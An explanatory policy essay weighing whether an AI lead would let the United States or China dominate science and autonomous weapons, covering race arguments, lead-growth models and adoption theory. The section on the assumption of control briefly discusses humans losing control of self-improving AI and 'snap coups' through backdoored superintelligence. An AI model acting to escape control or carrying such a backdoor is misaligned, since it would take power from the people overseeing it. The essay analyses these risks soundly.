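# Would Leading in AI Give the United States or China Dominance in Science and Autonomous Weapons?

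## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Many people in AI companies and governments believe that whichever of the United States and China has the better artificial intelligence will make most of the world's scientific discoveries, field the best autonomous weapons, and dominate the other as a result. In *The AI Balance of Power* (2026), Adam Segal describes the AI world as bipolar and names three American companies, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, as its largest engines of innovation. The better-known Chinese developers include DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. The best models are American. In The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026), Sullivan, national security adviser to President Biden, estimates their lead at about six months.

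Vladimir Putin made an early, short version of the claim when he predicted that the leader in AI would become "the ruler of the world," as TRENDS's *The AI Technology Race and Great Power Rivalry* reports. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has since given a much fuller version in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), which imagines AI as a country of 100 million geniuses in a data center. Its government could assign ten million of them to weapons research, ten million to making drones, ten million to general science, and so on. Against a nation that had such AI, one that lacked it or was three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. This version joins science and weapons in one claim because the same pool of machine labor serves both.

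### Four claims in one

The belief is easier to examine in pieces. It contains four claims, each of which asks more of the world than the one above it:

1. The country with the best AI makes most discoveries first.
2. It keeps the benefits of those discoveries to itself.
3. It fields better autonomous weapons than its rival.
4. Those weapons give it dominance over its rival.

Suppose an American laboratory uses AI to find a better battery material a year before anyone else would have, and publishes the result. Chinese battery makers read the paper and, because they already have the factories and suppliers, are the first to sell the new battery in quantity. China then gets most of the benefit of the American discovery. If the laboratory instead keeps the recipe secret, the United States has a battery that nobody else has, but it does not have a better weapon until someone designs a drone around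 the battery, the armed forces buy the drone, and a factory makes thousands of them. A country with slightly worse AI and more factories could still end up with the better drone fleet.

The last step in the claim, from better weapons to dominance, has failed in real wars. Mateusz, a writer at the research group Convergence Analysis, points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far stronger than its opponents but did not get the political outcome it fought for. The gap in power between the United States and China is much smaller, which in Mateusz's view makes a decisive American victory even less plausible. The comparison is imperfect because those wars were attempts to settle who would govern a country, and dominance over a rival might require less, such as being able to win any war at sea and set the terms of the peace. Still, the wars show that having better weapons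 is not enough to establish that a country would dominate its rival.

People who make the claim often don't explain these links. In *The Race to What?*, a critique of Amodei, Bauschard (2026) asks what the leader in AI is ahead in, by how much and for how long, and how a marginal advantage on a frontier model turns into military domination. These are fair questions, and each of the four claims needs its own answers.

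None of the four claims mentions a particular country, so if a given lead in AI would give the United States dominance over China, the same lead should give China dominance over the United States. Someone who accepts one and rejects the other must think that something besides AI makes the difference, perhaps factories, allies or a larger stock of chips. Whether American dominance would be good and whether racing for it would be wise are separate questions, which Mateusz treats as theses of their own. A person could accept all four claims and still think the race is a terrible idea.

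### Models, compute and lag

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. "General" excludes software built for a single job, such as predicting the shape of a protein. Last year's frontier models may no longer qualify, and a developer that trails the leaders can match them without ever having had a frontier model of its own.

A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it behaves. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and modify it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access to the model, which it can withdraw. Many Chinese models are open-weight, and the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, notes that they have found customers abroad, including some American technology companies. People often loosely call open-weight models "open-source",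 but in software that term normally means that the developer has also released what is needed to build the program.

Compute means the chips and computing time used to train and run AI models. A country needs compute to build a frontier model and more to run millions of copies of it on scientific or military problems, so data center capacity limits the size of Amodei's country of geniuses. American firms control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms around 10 percent, according to a January 2026 article by Colin Kahl in Foreign Affairs.

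Lag is the time a follower takes to reach a capability that the leader has already shown. If an American model first performs a task in January and a Chinese model first performs it in July, the lag on that task is six months. The lag may differ on other tasks, so a single figure for a whole country is some kind of average.

Lag measures time, but the gap in capability between two models also depends on how fast models improve. If capability rises at a steady rate *r* and the follower's lag is *L*, the follower trails by *r* × *L*. If the rate of progress doubles while the lag stays at six months, the follower ends up twice as far behind in capability. So the gap can widen while the lag stays constant, and two people who disagree about whether China is catching up may be looking at different quantities. The size of the lag also matters when judging the more dramatic comparisons, such as Amodei's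 Marines and swordsmen, who are three years apart in AI, six times the lead that Sullivan described.

### Two meanings of "diffusion"

Writers on this subject use "diffusion" to mean two different things. It means exports in Amodei's criticism of the aim to "diffuse our technology stack around the world", and domestic use when Segal writes of middle powers that hope to gain by diffusing AI into their economies. Sullivan and Tal Feldman define it as the spread and adoption of AI systems abroad, which includes some of both.

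It is better to use separate words for spread and adoption. Spread is the passage of a technology from the leading country to others, through sale, publication, copying or theft. Adoption is the use of a technology throughout a country's own economy, laboratories or armed forces. Spread reduces a leader's advantage because rivals get the same technology, while adoption at home increases that advantage because the leader gets more out of what it has. Spread can also happen much faster. Another country can obtain an open-weight model by downloading a file, but its hospitals and army may then need years to make good use of it.

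In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* (2025), Kahl and Mitre make a similar distinction. They count at least five races between the United States and China, where most commentators see one. They treat the race to innovate as separate from the races to bring AI into national security organizations and into the economy, and from the race to shape the AI technology that the rest of the world uses, so a country could win one and lose another.

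### Autonomous weapons and decisive advantage

The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that governments have not agreed on an international definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The American definition, from the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers any weapon that, after activation, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It depends on the human's role rather than the machine's sophistication. A crude drone that searches a field and dives on whatever its software classifies as a tank is therefore autonomous, while a drone that a pilot steers into a tank by video is not, even if advanced AI helped to design it.

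Academics use different terms, such as a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) roughly equates these with two Pentagon categories: semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, and operator-supervised weapons, which select targets themselves while a person watches and can step in. Writers often use such terms interchangeably, which can make claims about who is ahead in "autonomous weapons" hard to compare. The official wording may also change, because a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that the revision will matter only if it changes the definition itself.

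A decision-support system is software that analyzes data and proposes targets or plans to human commanders, who then decide. Militaries can use frontier models this way in a war without any weapon choosing its own target. Segal reports that the American armed forces used Anthropic's Claude to support operations in Iran, but that alone is not evidence that the United States has better autonomous weapons.

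The strongest term in the debate is decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined it in the 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a lead in technology and other areas large enough for its holder "to achieve complete world domination". This is much more than having the better army. It is also more than dominance over one rival, although a country that could dominate a nuclear-armed great power would presumably be close to having a decisive strategic advantage.

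Advocates of racing tend to use softer or vaguer phrases. In the *The Free World Must Prevail* section of Situational Awareness (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote that superintelligence would give a "decisive military advantage", perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. Amodei has written of "robust military superiority". Mateusz argues that such phrases mean the same thing as Bostrom's. That conclusion may be too hasty, since a country can be robustly superior to a rival and still be unable to impose its will on it.

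According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Bostrom's phrase became popular in American policy circles after the release of ChatGPT, as shorthand for the belief that whoever first built human-level AI would seize lasting dominance. The Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) criticizes as hubris a related belief in Washington that the United States could "lock in" its advantage over China through chip design, cloud infrastructure and frontier innovation.

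### The assumptions behind the dispute

Much of the disagreement comes from unstated assumptions. In their Foreign Affairs article *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) ask three questions meant to make these assumptions explicit.

The first question is whether AI is heading for superintelligence, here meaning an AI that far outpaces humans and can improve itself. The alternative is "bounded and jagged" intelligence, which is very strong in areas such as mathematics or coding, weaker in judgment or physical work, and subject to limits that last at least for a while.

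They then ask whether breakthroughs are easy to copy. A follower might steal the weights, find ways to train on older chips, or use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. But copying is hard if frontier capability depends on hardware, data, talent and institutional experience that a follower can't steal.

Their third question is whether China is racing for the frontier or putting its resources into adoption and exports, expecting that it can imitate American advances later. The three questions have two possible answers each, which makes eight possible worlds.

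| | China races for the frontier | China does not race |
|---|---|---|
| **Superintelligence, hard to copy** | Something like an arms race, in which whoever arrives first could gain enduring advantages | The United States stands alone at the frontier, for a time |
| **Superintelligence, easy to copy** | Very powerful AI proliferates, and defense and resilience matter most | The United States has a brief window before others follow |
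| **Bounded AI, hard to copy** | A grinding contest of innovation | A comfortable American lead |
| **Bounded AI, easy to copy** | A contest to develop and sell systems fastest | AI resembles earlier technologies such as 5G |

The claim that the AI leader will dominate its rival is strongest in the top row. Sullivan and Feldman write that if progress leads to superintelligence, even a narrow lead could prove decisive. Some people go further and argue that once AI begins to improve itself, the leader pulls away for good, but Sullivan and Feldman treat that as the limiting case and do not assume it. In the next row, the AI is just as powerful but the advantage may not last, though they still see danger in letting a rival arrive first, even briefly. In the bottom row, no country could monopolize the technology for long, so the claim is weak even before weapons are considered. AI Frontiers' *Three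 Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (2026) also concludes, by a different argument, that breakaway dominance requires a breakthrough its owner can defend, and there may not be one.

The framework covers whether rivals can copy the leader's AI but not whether they can copy what that AI discovers, an omission that matters for science. A rival that cannot train a model like the leader's may still be able to read a published paper, analyze a drug or take apart a captured drone. The leader may therefore not keep the benefits of its discoveries to itself, even if its AI is hard to copy.

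The United States also leads in most of the eight worlds. Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge that China might get there first and say that the United States would then have to manage the harm, but they do not develop that case. They also acknowledge other simplifications, noting that each axis could be a spectrum and that policy can move a country along it, since tighter export controls on chips make catching up harder.

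Answers to these questions fall into three broad views. The first, which Amodei and Aschenbrenner represent, is that the AI leader would win in both science and weapons, because sufficiently capable AI speeds up everything else. The second is that adoption and industry matter more than having the best model, so the race may depend on which country puts AI to work across its economy, as Sebastian Mallaby suggests in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"* (2026). The third is that rivals would erase the lead by copying the leader's advances. The Lowy Institute's analyst leans toward this view, expecting Chinese laboratories to follow closely even if an American one builds superintelligence first.

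## The view that the AI leader would win both contests

The belief that a lead in AI would carry over into science and weapons grew out of an older idea about self-improving machines. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good suggested that an "ultraintelligent machine" would be better than people at designing machines, so it could design a still better one, and the cycle could continue until machines far surpassed humans. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* treats Good's "intelligence explosion" as a precursor of Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage. The argument considered here adds that the country leading in AI would also far surpass its rival.

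Assembled from its strongest versions, the argument has five premises:

1. AI systems can do the work of researchers and engineers.
2. Whoever has one such system can run thousands or millions of copies of it.
3. The copies speed up AI research itself, so the leader pulls further ahead.
4. The leader can turn the same labor to science or to weapons as it chooses.
5. The resulting gap is large enough to be decisive.

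Events could prove any of these claims wrong. People can already check whether AI does research and whether developers can copy it. The claim that automated research makes a lead grow is partly measurable and partly a forecast. The claims about weapons and a decisive gap are mostly forecasts, which advocates support largely with analogies to past wars.

### Researchers that can be copied

*When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, describes how far the company had automated its own work. One project tested whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Teams were scored on the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. A group of Anthropic's Claude agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of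 combined working time, using about $18,000 of compute.

The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Anthropic thinks people are still better at choosing problems and recognizing dead ends. The project ran entirely on computers, so it was easier to automate than work that needs a chemistry laboratory or a missile range.

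Copying an AI researcher could greatly multiply its output. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine a developer running 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed, nominally matching the output of a million researchers. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.) They note that even if this workforce made AI progress only ten times faster, it would fit a decade of development into one year. Assuming a speedup so much smaller than the increase in workforce seems reasonable, because a million researchers would duplicate one another's work and wait for the same chips.

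Copies of an AI need chips to run, so Hendrycks and his coauthors expect national power to depend on both the quality of a country's AI and the number of chips available to run it. However, a large machine workforce does not automatically change much. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), an OpenAI paper, estimates that the United States has more than five million AI chips, which could produce in a single day several times as much text as all the books ever written. The paper says that output on this scale had not yet changed the foundations of national power, either because the models were not good enough or because nobody had learned to use them properly.

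### Why the lead would grow

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this view the "dominance doctrine". They explain that its holders expect a small lead to become a large one once AI systems do most or all AI research, because the pace of research would then depend on the best available AI rather than on human ability. Even shortages of chips or energy might ease if AI can design better hardware. The developer with the best AI would therefore improve fastest, and the gap "could only grow over time".

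This conclusion needs more than a feedback loop. Let *C* be the research capacity of a country's AI, and suppose it grows according to

dC/dt = k · Cᵖ

where *k* sets the speed and *p* measures how strongly the AI's own work feeds back into its improvement. Let the follower move along the same curve with a lag of six months. If *p* = 1, growth is exponential. When capacity doubles every six months, the leader always has exactly twice the follower's capacity. The absolute gap grows, but the follower never falls further behind in proportion or in time.

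If *p* = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the leader completes its fourth after a little more than eleven months, before the follower has completed its first. With the same six-month lag, the leader then has more than eight times the follower's capacity. Advocates of the dominance doctrine have this case in mind, but nobody knows whether AI research behaves this way for long enough to matter. If *p* is below 1, the leader's proportional advantage shrinks.

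The lag can lengthen only if the leader has something the follower lacks. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argues that this is compute. More chips allow more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and AI models do a growing share of this work. Anthropic concludes that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage" and then into a durable lead. Even in this version, the growth of the lead depends on policy. Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if the government tightened chip controls and stopped Chinese developers from distilling American models (training their own models on the outputs).

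*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes both forces in one model, where some improvements feed back into the developer that made them and others pass to rivals. Its strategic parameters are illustrative, so the model can't show which force is stronger. Amodei was also fairly cautious in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), where he thought there was "at least the possibility" that AI's help in building smarter AI would turn a temporary American lead into a durable one.

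AI already speeds up research inside the leading companies, but this does not show that it can run the research largely by itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes AI that assists researchers from a reliable and highly autonomous cycle of improvement, and treats such a cycle as uncertain. Anthropic wrote in June that fully automated self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable. It also described a future in which progress levels off, though it thought this unlikely.

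### Turning the labor to science and weapons

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei forecasts that AI will probably reach the level of his "country of geniuses" if models keep improving predictably with compute for another year or two. He assigns ten million of the country's 100 million geniuses to military strategy and ten million to intelligence collection and analysis, in addition to the groups working on weapons research, drone manufacture and general science. Four of the five groups do military or intelligence work, and half of the geniuses are still unassigned. From this he infers that AI will probably contribute more than anything else to a country's military and economic strength.

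The inference works best if a shortage of skilled thinking is holding back science and weapons, which is most plausible for software. Anthropic claims that when a model gains a new ability in autonomous targeting or swarm coordination, its government could field that ability "in weeks, not years". An army that already owns suitable drones might do this with a software update. But ten million geniuses working on drone manufacture could redesign a factory and still need someone to build it and supply it with motors and batteries.

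Some difficulties with this view appear in Amodei's own essay. He notes that a drug candidate typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline, and he expects AI to "jam or overload" the system unless governments reform it. He also wants democracies to work together to ensure that they produce enough AI-powered drones. They would hardly need a policy for this if having the best AI were enough to secure production. He seems to think that governments can remove these obstacles, and that a country that does so while leading in AI will win.

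Situational Awareness makes a more radical argument. Aschenbrenner expects AI to solve robotics, after which robots would build more robot factories and the economy would grow by tens of percent a year. The leader would then have better designs and more of everything, including millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. If this happened quickly, a follower's existing factories would matter much less. But the argument also depends on a further forecast, that robots will work reliably in the physical world.

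Different uses of AI also compete for chips within the leading country. Compute used to design weapons cannot be used for medical research at the same time, and compute used for either is not improving the next model. A leader that puts most of its compute into AI research to extend its lead gets fewer weapons in the meantime, while turning to weapons early gives up some of that growth.

### How large a gap would be decisive

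Aschenbrenner's main evidence is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had dug in, but an American-led coalition with better sensors, guided munitions and early stealth aircraft defeated it in a ground war of 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He estimates that the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's and argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive.

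How large a military lead an AI lead would produce depends on how fast AI makes military technology advance. Aschenbrenner imagines a century of progress in less than a decade, or a little over ten years of progress per calendar year. At that rate, a lead of two to three years in AI would become a lead of roughly 20 to 30 years in military technology, about the size of the gap in the Gulf War. The six-month lead that Sullivan estimates would become a lead of only five or six years, about the difference between successive versions of the same weapon. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months might be enough, but only if AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it in that time.

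Amodei's comparison of Marines and swordsmen implies much faster progress. According to Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty and Superintelligence*, Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* envisioned AI compressing a century of scientific progress into about a decade. At that rate, a three-year lag would amount to some thirty years of progress, but more than four centuries separate medieval swordsmen from the Marines of the Second World War. Either Amodei now expects far greater acceleration or the comparison is a loose illustration. A thirty-year lead would still be formidable if the leader had turned the knowledge into equipment.

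Pruet and colleagues apply similar arithmetic to nuclear submarines, which deter attack because they are hard to find. Suppose that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century's progress at today's pace, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had made its first deployment. The technology for finding that submarine would already be fifty years beyond what its designers could have expected it to face at the end of its service life.

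They also explain how a small AI lead might suddenly matter. Some military plans contain traps, in which a move looks good for several steps and then turns out badly, as can happen when an army rearranges its supply lines. If only one side's AI can plan just far enough ahead to see past such a trap, that side can set traps the other won't see. A modest difference in planning ability may therefore have no effect for years and then a large one. But Pruet and colleagues leave open whether AI's gains will be gradual, abrupt or "spiky", with advances in a few narrow fields. They also ask whether ten times a rival's compute would even produce discoveries at a decisively faster pace.

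Writers also differ on what counts as decisive. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which a country can subdue its rivals in most contests while nuclear deterrence survives, from a "strategic monopoly", which overturns the nuclear balance and leaves rivals at its mercy. A cyberweapon that destroys a country's infrastructure might give subnuclear dominance. A strategic monopoly would take something like a way to locate every submarine and mobile launcher, or a near-perfect missile defense. They compare sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors' advantage over the Aztecs. Aschenbrenner makes the stronger claim that tiny drones, better sensors and mass-produced interceptors could disarm a nuclear power before it retaliated. The Gulf War is no evidence for that part of his argument, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

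### What the leader should do with its lead

People who share most of these premises disagree about what follows from them. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that supported the coalition. Tegmark notes that Amodei and the RAND Corporation call this strategy the "entente". Amodei hoped it might lead to an "eternal 1991", a phrase quoted by Amadori and colleagues, meaning a lasting version of the position democracies held when the Cold War ended.

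Amodei's later essays still called for the coalition and said more about chips. In 2025 he wrote that export controls were meant to prevent China from gaining military dominance, and that China should still enjoy AI's benefits in science and medicine. By 2026 he wanted the coalition to deny chips and chipmaking equipment to adversaries while staying open to countries that met its standards. The two aims he stated in 2025 are in some tension. If the same AI can do both scientific and weapons research, the coalition can share a finished drug with China, but it can't share the AI that discovered the drug without also sharing the ability to design weapons.

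Aschenbrenner would use a decisive lead to bargain. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would promise China noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting rules against the spread of dangerous AI. *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, also calls for "decisive technical superiority" over China, on the grounds that cooperation is unlikely. The same study notes that America's decisive nuclear advantage over the Soviet Union was very short-lived.

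Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states should not seek a strategic monopoly through AI. They accept that one might be possible, but argue that for this very reason rivals would not wait for a state to achieve it, and that trying would invite sabotage. They advise states to deter one another from seeking a monopoly, keep dangerous AI from terrorists and compete by ordinary means, such as making chips and drones at home. Their paper therefore strongly supports the belief that AI could bring dominance, but also warns against racing for it.

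### The assumption of control

Amadori and colleagues divide the dominance doctrine into three steps. Automated research gives one actor an AI lead that nobody can overcome, the actor turns its AI into a decisive strategic advantage, and it uses that advantage to neutralize its opponents, perhaps by forcing them to stop their own AI programs. Each step assumes that the leader can control the AI it has built. Believers in what the paper calls the "extinction doctrine" expect similarly fast progress and similarly powerful AI, but think that humanity will lose control of it. Evidence that AI is about to improve explosively would therefore support both doctrines without showing which is right.

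Hendrycks and his coauthors consider losing control "highly likely and the default" if people start fully automated AI research at full speed. Aschenbrenner is more hopeful, but his hope depends on the United States having a large enough lead to pause for, say, six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion and make the systems safe. A two-year lead would leave room for that pause, while a six-month lead would be gone by the end of it.

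Control could also fail inside the leading country. Amadori and colleagues describe "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligence, perhaps through a backdoor an engineer planted, takes over the state. The country would then not have won the race in the usual sense. Amodei shares some of this worry and writes that neither governments nor companies can safely have sole control of such AI.

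### The same argument with China ahead

The premises apply equally to a Chinese lead, and the American advocates mostly accept this. Anthropic points out that if a Chinese laboratory had been first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which finds and combines software vulnerabilities by itself, Beijing could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone else had a comparable model. Aschenbrenner thinks China could get ahead by building power plants faster and stealing American algorithms or model weights. A stolen automated researcher could start an intelligence explosion in China too, so his case for a lasting American lead assumes much better security at American laboratories.

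Amodei went further in 2025. He thought that even if the two countries had equally good AI, China could probably direct more talent and money to military uses, and its large industrial base might then help it take a commanding lead in everything. If industry decides the outcome when the AI is equal, it presumably still matters when one side is a few months ahead. Anthropic similarly writes that China could overcome weaker models by adopting them faster, although it still ranks model intelligence as the most important part of the competition.

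American accounts attribute similar beliefs to China. According to Anthropic, strategists in the People's Liberation Army see the "intelligentization" of their forces as the way to catch up with the American military and eventually surpass it. CNAS lists Xi Jinping among the leaders who have spoken about how serious AI's effects will be. These are second-hand descriptions by organizations that want the United States to stay ahead. The beliefs they describe are also weaker than the full claim, since a general can think AI is essential to modern war without believing that the country with the best model will dominate the other.

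### Who makes the argument

Many of the argument's leading advocates stand to gain if governments believe it. Anthropic, for example, sells frontier models, and the chip controls it supports would hold back its Chinese competitors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, noted that the company issued its warning about self-improving AI as it prepared to go public. But a government that sees AI as a decisive weapon may restrict sales as well as become a large customer. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* cites reports that Anthropic had placed engineers at the National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations, and describes a Commerce Department order to cut off foreign nationals' access to the company's two newest models.

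When Aschenbrenner published his thesis, he was raising money for an investment fund based on it, Lawfare reported. Aalborg University puts the fund at more than $1.5 billion. Some of his forecasts have held up. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds him more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. That record gives some support to his premises about AI progress and much less to his account of how rival states would behave. Wang's company sold data to the developers in the race. OpenAI sells frontier models, although Pruet and colleagues take no side on whether a lead would be decisive.

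Amadori and colleagues quote an Anthropic pitch deck, reported by TechCrunch, that also assumed a lead would grow. It predicted that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Sullivan's 2026 estimate still put Chinese developers close behind.

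## The view that adoption and industry matter more than the best model

A country can be first with a new technology and still gain less from it than a rival that uses it more widely. In the 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that past industrial revolutions favored the countries that adopted fundamental technologies across their whole economies, whether or not they had invented them. Ding calls this "diffusion". If he is right, a six-month lead in models is a poor predictor of which country will benefit most from AI.

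### Why the gains come late

The theory concerns general-purpose technologies, such as steam power, electricity and the computer. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) defines these as technologies that keep improving for a long time, have many different uses in many industries, and depend on other inventions developed around them to produce their benefits. Screws don't qualify because nearly every industry uses them for the same purpose, to fasten things.

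Electricity shows why the gains take so long. Early factories drove all their machines from one steam engine, through shafts and belts. Replacing the engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The main gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor, which meant redesigning the whole power system and often the building's layout. Industrial dynamos appeared in the 1870s, but electricity did not have its full effect on manufacturing productivity until the 1920s.

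Working out these changes for each industry took many competent engineers, not just a few brilliant ones. Ding therefore gives most weight to "skill infrastructure", the colleges, training programs and technical associations that widen the pool of people who can apply a technology. He told Wang (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, that for AI this means supporting routes into AI engineering such as community colleges and skill certificates.

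The older "leading sector" theory holds that countries rise by dominating innovation in new, fast-growing industries. It emphasizes star inventors, advanced research and keeping secrets from leaking. The belief that the country with the best model will win is close to this theory, and Ding thinks American chip controls rest on it. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he extends his criticism of the theory to excitement about China's electric cars. He points out that advances in AI are changing the car industry, while advances in electric cars are not changing AI.

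A follower can put a technology to wide use before the leader does if its lag is shorter than the time it saves by adopting faster. For example, if the leader takes ten years and the follower starts six months later but takes only eight, the follower finishes a year and a half ahead.

### The United States, Germany and Japan

The United States sustained faster growth than Germany or Britain in the second industrial revolution, roughly 1870 to 1914, even though Germany had some of the world's best scientists and a dominant chemical industry. Advocates of the leading-sector theory treat Germany's rise as a model case.

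Ding's explanation is machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, which cut metal to shape. With precise enough tools, a factory can make interchangeable parts, so workers can assemble a product without filing each piece to fit. American companies adapted these methods to almost every branch of industry. They similarly spread basic chemical processes across many industries, although German inventors excelled in chemistry, as Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) recount in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a set of reviews with a reply from Ding.

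Electric motors supplied under 5 percent of the installed horsepower in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55 percent in 1919. In Germany their share rose from 20 percent in 1907 to 76 percent in 1933, which Ding and Dafoe consider a similar pace. Germany still had lower productivity than the United States, and Ding and Dafoe say its factories absorbed the new systems inefficiently. Motors' share of horsepower is therefore a poor measure of adoption, and the number of AI subscriptions may be no better. The United States also had a larger population and home market than Germany, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of adoption.

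Japan's challenge to the United States in the late twentieth century is a better test, because Ding can compare industries within one country. Japanese productivity growth kept pace with American growth in industries that produced information technology, but fell far behind in industries that used it intensively. Japan's lead in making the technology evidently did not ensure that other companies used it well.

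One of the reviewers, David Kang, thinks Japan was too small to overtake the United States and too reluctant to reform its economy. Ding replies that Japan's economy reached 71 percent of the size of America's in the early 1990s, while China's is now about 65 percent. That is a reasonable answer on size, but the point about reform is harder to dismiss, because a country that avoids reform may adopt technology slowly for the same political reasons.

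### China's adoption record

Ding's assessment of China is less favorable than the country's reputation for technology would suggest. Ding writes in *China's AI Implementation Gap* that over 85 percent of American firms used cloud computing in 2018, more than double the Chinese rate. A 2020 report found that fewer than one in ten small and medium-sized Chinese companies had begun using data-based predictions to improve their operations. China ranked 83rd on an international index of access to and use of information technology, 67 places below the United States.

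He also sees a shortage of skills in China, which graduates more students in science and engineering than the United States but had less than half as many AI practitioners. Many of its universities lacked the computing resources to give students practical experience. Censorship is another obstacle, because developers must keep language models within political limits even though the models can produce text on any subject.

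Most of these numbers date from 2020 or earlier, so they describe how China adopted older technologies. They are relevant to AI because companies often use it through the cloud, but they don't measure how quickly Chinese companies are adopting AI now. Ding said in April 2025 that it was too early to judge how well China would adopt AI at scale in its economy or armed forces.

Later evidence suggests that China is at least trying hard to spread the use of AI. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Congress that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (Chan, 2026). A national program called AI Plus promotes its use in manufacturing, health care, scientific research and government services. Chan describes China as running several AI races at once, in model efficiency,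 adoption and integration into physical products.

Progress in one race helps in the others. Chinese developers often use designs that activate only part of a model for each piece of text, and they store the model's numbers less precisely. Both techniques make models cheaper to run, so more businesses can afford to use them. Chinese manufacturers can then put AI into cars, phones and robots using their existing supply chains. The robot maker Unitree reported producing more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

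China emphasizes adoption partly because its companies have less money and fewer chips. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, and export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy. An essay in American Affairs suggests that the emphasis on applications may nevertheless be a sincere choice. If China could get more chips, a country that had settled for second best would presumably try to build the most advanced models, while one that believed in adoption might put much of the new compute into running models for factories and hospitals. Some Chinese companies do want to build the most advanced models, and DeepSeek and Alibaba both talk about reaching artificial general intelligence.

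Chan's best evidence of success is that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. But downloads mostly measure how widely the models have spread. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, for example, so an American company gets the productivity gain from a Chinese model. Robot production is also weak evidence of adoption in China, because Chinese carmakers are still experimenting with humanoid robots on their assembly lines. Neither figure measures how many American and Chinese companies have changed their routine work because of AI.

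AI Plus will test another of Ding's claims. He thinks central direction can work for high-speed rail but is much less effective for a general-purpose technology, which small businesses must choose to adopt for their own reasons. He cites as a warning the Soviet Union, which pioneered new technologies but lacked the market institutions to spread them widely. By the same reasoning, if China had the best model but its companies made little use of it, the United States could still gain more from AI.

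### Money and organization in war

The political scientist Michael Horowitz makes the military version of this argument in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). He proposes that which countries benefit from a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an armed force must change to use it, an idea he calls adoption-capacity theory. An expensive innovation that fits existing habits favors rich, established powers. One that requires armed forces to change how they recruit, train and fight can favor a newcomer, because a successful military may be attached to the methods that made it successful.

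Adopting aircraft carriers took money and reorganization. Britain led at first, and in 1918 commissioned HMS Argus, the first carrier with a full-length flat deck. The cost kept most countries from following. Those that could afford carriers still had to train pilots and deck crews, and persuade officers who had made their careers in battleships that aircraft should be the fleet's main weapon. This was harder in Britain because the air force controlled naval aviation for most of the period between the wars. By 1942 the United States and Japan were fighting major battles with groups of carriers, and Britain had lost its early lead in carrier warfare.

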